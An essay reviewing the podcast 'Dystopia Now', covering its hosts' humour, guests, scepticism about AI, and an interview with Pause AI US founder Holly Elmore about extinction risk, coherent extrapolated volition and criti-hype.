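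The objection to Olah's appearance is that an AI company gains respectability by standing beside a critic of AI. The Vatican might reply that it wanted the people who make the technology to hear it. The hosts' reading list includes both the encyclical and Olah's full speech, so listeners can judge whether he softened the Pope's message.

### How the jokes work

The hosts' favourite joke is to restate what a billionaire or philosopher believes in the plainest possible words. In a bonus episode from March 2025 with the comedian Kenice Mobley, they compared Jeff Bezos's plan for people to live in giant cylinders in space with Elon Musk's plan to "nuke Mars". Bezos has in fact promoted rotating space colonies, and Musk has suggested warming Mars with nuclear explosions.

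They also borrow their opponents' insults. In an episode on life extension, they call themselves "a couple of decel deathists". A decel wants to slow technology down, and a deathist accepts that people should die. They mock their subjects in episode titles such as "Bryan Johnson, Mortal", about an entrepreneur who is trying not to age, and "The Crapture", about Christians who embrace transhumanism.

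This is a good way to explain unfamiliar ideas, because listeners have to understand a belief before they can laugh at it, but it is a poor way to test them. Plenty of true things sound ridiculous in one sentence, and laughing at the idea of a superintelligence that kills everyone doesn't show whether it could happen. The jokes work best on people's behaviour, such as Mark Zuckerberg building a bunker while his company pursues superintelligence, because they only need to show that the behaviour is absurd.

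### The guests

Linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna, two of the most prominent critics of AI hype to appear on the show, came on in April 2026 to discuss their book *The AI Con*. They also host *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast from Gebru's institute, DAIR, so they are close allies of the show. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science journalist, appeared in August 2025 to discuss his book *More Everything Forever*. He argues that Silicon Valley's dreams of Mars colonies and digital immortality hide a desire for control and often rest on pseudoscience.

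Several guests are scholars. Alexander Thomas, a filmmaker who wrote a book on transhumanism and capitalism, has been on three times. Quinn Slobodian, a historian of neoliberalism at Boston University, has been on twice, the second time with the technology writer Ben Tarnoff to discuss their book *Muskism*. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and antitrust campaigner, discussed surveillance pricing. These guests mostly study power and money, so they are better placed to explain why companies want AGI than to judge whether companies can build it.

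Journalists make up another large group of guests. Gil Duran talked about network states, the new territories that some tech billionaires would like to govern. Jacob Silverman came on twice to discuss the industry's move to the right, and Taylor Lorenz covered online privacy and the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Eoin Higgins discussed his book on billionaires and the media, and Ellen Huet discussed her book on a wellness company she calls a cult.

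The comedians include Gondelman and Mobley. The political guests include Oliver Larkin, a democratic socialist running for Congress in Florida; Austin Ahlman, an independent running in Nebraska; and Dean Preston, a progressive politician from San Francisco who told the hosts about the tech money spent against him. The hosts also interviewed a secretary from the Cuban embassy.

Simone and Malcolm Collins, who campaign for people to have more children, are discussed in "TESCREAL Parents" (8 August 2025) but were almost certainly not guests. In the episode notes, the hosts say they will explore the couple's "secular religion" and runs for office, and they don't introduce the Collinses the way they introduce guests. The notes also describe a "dark journey" with the couple, which could suggest an interview.

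From late May 2025 to mid-June 2026, no guest on the free feed came from an AI company or an AI safety organisation, so listeners heard the doomers' arguments from people who reject them, at least until Holly Elmore's interview in November 2026.

Many episodes are mainly about subjects other than AI. The hosts don't mention AI in their notes to thirteen of the twenty episodes from 7 November 2025 to 28 May 2026, though it may have come up in the conversations. Four of the thirteen are on related subjects: the Unabomber, effective altruism, human extinction and internet slang, which includes "slop", a word for low-quality AI content. The other nine include the two on Jeffrey Epstein and those on Cuba, imperialism and Larkin's campaign.

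### Doubts about what AI can do

Willett and Torres are often sceptical of AI's abilities as well as its makers. In a July 2025 discussion of a Meta data centre and water rationing in Georgia, they asked who needs a shower "when you can have a bad search engine". Their reading list that week included "ChatGPT Is Bullshit", a philosophy paper arguing that chatbots produce text without regard for whether it is true.

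In "The Distant Future: 2025 Expectations versus Reality" (28 December 2025), the hosts looked back at what people had thought technology would achieve by 2025. The episode notes include the question "Is AGI right around the corner, again?" and then turn to the AI bubble. The hosts had a strong case on the old forecasts, since 2025 ended without the singularity that Yudkowsky had once predicted for that year.

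Late 2025 turned out to be a bad time to conclude that AI progress was running out, though. *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes how even prominent AI insiders had doubts then, and how updates later made several major models much better at writing software. By early February the mood had swung back to enthusiasm. There could still be a bubble, because investors can pay too much for a technology that works.

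Bender and Hanna's interview on 23 April 2026 raises the question of whether language models understand language. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper. They meant that a language model strings words together according to how often those words appear together in its training text, without reference to meaning. If so, a model may sound intelligent while understanding nothing.

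It is now clear that such a system can do original intellectual work, though many people have gone on to conclude that it can't. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Claude's training text could not have contained the answer, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

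The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a chatbot's mistake would have failed the check even if it sounded right. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A narrower form of the parrot argument still holds. A correct proof doesn't show that Claude understands mathematics as a person does. Alpöge also guided the approach until, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answer. A computer can't do that for most legal advice, medical decisions or military intelligence, where a fluent mistake can do damage. In October 2026 Willett and Torres recommended an article by Gebru and Bender on this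 danger, about an error-prone AI that they said had nearly started a world war.

The hosts' doubts about reliability are therefore still reasonable, but "bad search engine" no longer fairly describes the best systems. Torres's argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, and the companies' success now looks more plausible than when the hosts laughed at the forecasts for 2025.

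## How have AI safety people and their critics received the show?

AI safety researchers do not appear to have publicly reviewed *Dystopia Now* or responded to any of its episodes. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, and later Ozy Brennan, objected to the TESCREAL argument, but they were responding to Torres's writing rather than the podcast. The show's closest contact with the AI safety world was a guest appearance by Holly Elmore of Pause AI US in November 2026.

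### Holly Elmore's campaign

The free part of the episode lasts 56 minutes. Willett and Torres promised listeners a conversation about the "culty social life" of effective altruism and about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of what a superintelligence should aim for. Only Patreon members can hear the rest, which includes a discussion of whether talk of human extinction is a distraction.

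Apart from Elmore's own website, Torres and Willett's only recommended reading was *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a nearly two-hour interview with Elmore on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*. Elmore shared the interview with her newsletter readers on 1 July 2026. The recommendation is surprising because Torres and Willett's show mocks doomers, and Shapira runs *Doom Debates* to warn people that AI may soon kill everyone.

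Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard. Her organisation wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to build it safely. The group began by protesting outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco, but now mostly helps voters talk to their elected representatives, and Elmore has moved to Washington to be closer to that work. She says that 60% to 80% of the public supports the group's platform, depending on the question, though it is easier to support a pause in a poll than to vote for a politician because of it.

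When asked, Elmore put the chance of disaster at 50 to 60%, which makes her an AI doomer in the ordinary, neutral sense. She added that she doesn't really think in such numbers and just finds the risk too high to accept.

### Why Elmore left effective altruism

Elmore told Shapira that she was already in the movement when advanced AI still seemed remote. As she became convinced of the danger, she asked why nobody was explaining it to the public. She was told that the subject sounded weird and would make the movement look bad, so its members should solve the problem themselves.

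ChatGPT made the question urgent for her. She thought that if a company could get a machine to use natural language mainly by adding computing power, there was probably no other major barrier to much more capable systems. Polls found that most American adults favoured the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in an open letter. She expected effective altruists to seize this opportunity, but they showed little interest.

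She also tried to get money for a campaign. She had worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose main client was Open Philanthropy, so she knew how to suggest a new cause to the funder. By her account, its staff gave nonsensical reasons for refusing, although they were paying for quick studies of far stranger causes.

Elmore's final disappointment came when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She thought the book was excellent material for the public and organised launch events in about four American cities. She expected equal enthusiasm on LessWrong, the rationalist forum Yudkowsky founded, but found its members more excited by criticisms of the book. She decided that their work "wasn't really about saving the world".

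A kinder explanation is that LessWrong exists to discuss new ideas, and its readers had known Yudkowsky's argument for years. Shapira recalls the people who run the site saying this. Someone can also fear AI and still think a book makes the case badly.

Elmore's other complaint is about jobs and status. She says that nearly everyone doing technical safety research now works for an AI company or needs a company's permission to study its models. In June 2025 she wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (2022), her running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the movement had a "serious courage problem" and that many of its members cared more about belonging to a technical elite than about what happened to the world. That November, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy's circle for Anthropic. She replied only "Sellout", which prompted *The moral critic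 of the AI industry*, a question-and-answer article about her on LessWrong.

It is much harder to know why someone moved from a charity to an AI company than to check that they did. Shapira pressed Elmore on this, arguing that critics should give people the benefit of the doubt about their motives. Elmore answered that the AI industry depends on getting the benefit of the doubt. That may be true, but it doesn't make her guesses about particular people more accurate. Her case for outside regulation doesn't need those guesses, because if safety researchers depend on the companies for access, that is a problem even when all of them mean well.

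### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, understood more and had thought for longer. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". Volition is what people want. The AI extrapolates it by working out how their wishes would change with better knowledge and more reflection, and the result is coherent where different people's extrapolated wishes agree.

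Suppose someone asks for the glass on the left without knowing that it contains poison. A machine that obeys the request hands it over, but one that follows the person's extrapolated volition hands over the other glass, because they would choose it if they knew about the poison.

Most political questions are harder. A town might vote to keep a factory open without knowing that it is making people ill. Some residents would want to close it if they knew, while others might accept the risk to keep their jobs. The AI would have to predict how each of them would weigh health against work after years of informed thought. Nobody could check the prediction by asking, because those better-informed residents don't exist. If the town stayed divided, the AI would also need a rule for how much agreement is enough.

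The idea is attractive because programmers don't have to write their own moral opinions into the machine. People have been confidently wrong about slavery and much else, so it would be dangerous to make any generation's values permanent. Yudkowsky also wanted to prevent a small group of programmers from choosing the future for everyone else.

Willett and Torres call the concept "part of TESCREAL utopianism". The description is historically fair, since Yudkowsky came up with the concept while hoping for a transhumanist future, but the proposal doesn't require that future. If humanity would prefer, after reflection, to remain as it is, the AI is supposed to respect that.

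A stronger objection concerns hierarchy, which is also in the episode's title. A machine would rule according to what people *would* say, even when they were saying something else. Its builders would still have to decide whose wishes count and what kind of reflection improves them, and these decisions could change the result.

Elmore's own objection to technical solutions is similar. In the *Doom Debates* interview, she lists several things an aligned AI might do, including acting on what would be good for us if we were smarter, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea. She doubts that any such design could be enough. She argues that a machine powerful enough to do people a great deal of good could do them even more harm, so somebody has to govern it.

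Elmore is harsher about Anthropic, where the philosopher Amanda Askell leads the work on Claude's values. Elmore asks why one person is allowed to write the values of a "successor species", and calls this "the coup of a lifetime". Shapira replies that Askell has a team and can take other people's views into account. Consulting more people would help, but Anthropic would still choose whom to consult and when to stop. Yudkowsky's proposal was meant to avoid that kind of private control, though it wouldn't give voters a say either.

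### Where Elmore and the hosts agree

Elmore and Torres both spent years in effective altruism and now consider much of it dangerous. Torres objects that hardly anyone has agreed to the posthuman future, and Elmore describes the companies' ambitions as "a coup of everyone on Earth". Both want AI companies to stop working towards superintelligence.

The hosts and Elmore disagree about Yudkowsky. A year before Elmore appeared on the show, the hosts spent an hour making fun of him and his book. Elmore says she still hears every day about people who joined the pause movement after reading it. She finds him too reluctant to work with ordinary people, but she is grateful for his influence and says his institute and her organisation share their highest goal, the treaty.

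Elmore and Torres may also want different things after a pause. Elmore allows that people might one day restart AI development and "go somewhere cool eventually". Torres thinks that even a controllable superintelligence would probably end our species if its makers gave it the TESCREAL worldview. But Elmore is not asking for posthumans to take over, and she wants elected governments to decide what comes next, so she doesn't fit Torres's definition of a TESCREAList. She appeared on the show as someone who shares the doomers' fear but rejects much of the movement that taught it to her.

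### Is talk of extinction a distraction?

Many critics of the AI industry think that stories about existential risk draw attention away from the harms of generative AI. In *Don’t Fear the “Rogue” AI*, an episode of another podcast, Marx (2026) and Eryk Salvaggio discuss how the big technology companies' stories have this effect. The worry is understandable because legislators have limited time, and a company may prefer a hearing about a machine that doesn't exist yet to one about the product it sells now.

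Elmore puts extinction first, but in the *Doom Debates* interview she also talks about terrorism, the military's use of Claude, and people who stop sleeping because they can't leave their AI tools alone. She says members of Pause AI US have all kinds of concerns. This makes it harder to argue that someone has to choose between worrying about extinction and worrying about other harms.

The distraction argument still partly applies to a campaign for a pause, because a pause would mostly affect future models. Today's chatbots would stay on the market, and surveillance pricing, which the hosts have criticised, would continue. People mainly worried about these products and practices would need other laws as well.

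Torres thinks the AI companies' plans could cause human extinction and has written a history of the idea, so Torres can hardly call the whole subject a distraction. They disagree with the doomers about which kind of extinction to worry about.

### Does the criti-hype complaint apply to Elmore?

Four weeks before Elmore's episode, the hosts spent 69 minutes discussing "criti-hype" with the filmmaker and philosopher Alexander Thomas. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term for criticism that takes a technology's promotional claims for granted. If a critic warns that a company's product could end the world, investors may conclude that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The company can then present itself as the responsible expert governments should consult.

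Thomas and the hosts applied the complaint to AI consciousness and "AI welfare", the idea that AI systems may have interests people ought to protect. In their notes, Willett and Torres say that TESCREAL ideologies framed debate and criticism in the companies' terms from the start. Someone who argues about how kindly to treat Claude has already accepted that it may be possible to be kind to it. Three days later, Torres (2026) wrote in *Humor and Dread* that Claude almost certainly has no conscious experiences and that Anthropic is training its AIs to act as if they had feelings.

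Elmore does take some of the companies' claims as her starting point. Shortly before the *Doom Debates* interview, the American government had used export controls to stop Anthropic from releasing its model Fable. Elmore was delighted, and argued that if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said, nobody should release it. Shapira pointed out that Anthropic hadn't called Fable too dangerous to release. Elmore replied that it had said this about another model, Mythos, and then decided that safeguards would be enough. She also rejects the view that AI isn't powerful, which she and Shapira associate with Emily Bender and others.

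So Elmore fits the first half of the complaint but not the second. Her campaign is poor advertising for the companies because it would have the government take their product off the market, which would cost them a great deal. She also limits her own use of chatbots and thinks that investing in AI companies corrupts people's judgement.

Elmore makes a version of the complaint herself. In her view, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz encourages readers to trust AI companies by warning of catastrophe while writing fondly about Claude. She compares this to regulatory capture, in which a bank's inspector makes friends at the bank and begins to feel like one of its staff. Shapira defends Mowshowitz as a careful analyst who keeps reminding readers of the danger. Elmore judges people by what they do about their warnings. This is a better test than whether they believe that AI is powerful, because a critic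 can accept a company's claim that AI is powerful simply because it is true.

### Endorsements and ratings

The show has had a warmer welcome from other critics of Silicon Valley. Gil Duran joined Willett and Torres for an early episode and then urged readers of The Nerd Reich to subscribe, partly because the conversation gave a good overview of Duran's own work. The endorsement is sincere, but it comes from an ally and is weak evidence of how the show sounds to someone who disagrees with it. The same would be true of praise from Bender, Hanna or Becker.

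Ordinary listeners seem to like the show too. The podcast directory Rephonic lists its average rating as 4.8 out of 5, from 292 ratings across several platforms, probably as of November 2025. Reviewers praised the humour and the explanations, and one said the sound had improved. Rephonic's summary also mentions some complaints about the substance of the discussions but gives no details.

These numbers come from people who chose to leave a rating, and fans are more likely to do that than people who stopped after ten minutes. Rephonic also lists *The Nerd Reich*, *Tech Won't Save Us* and *Better Offline* among podcasts with a similar audience, which suggests that many listeners already distrusted the industry. Their high ratings show that the hosts entertain their audience, but not whether the hosts are right about AI.

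### The planned institute

On 19 October 2026, Torres announced talks with about 15 academics and activists about founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute", with a small amount of money to start. The institute might also publish Torres's book on the movement, which has been nearly finished since April but Bloomsbury cannot release until spring 2028.

The institute still had no name on 9 November, and Torres was looking for funders. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) hoped that the young progressives who had just won seats in Congress would listen to the institute. Torres also saw signs that the ideas were spreading, including homemade magazines about TESCREAL in Seattle and a *New York Times* profile that discussed Dario Amodei's links to effective altruism and rationalism. Both are evidence of interest in the subject, but neither shows that the podcast caused it. The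 profile may just reflect how important Amodei has become.
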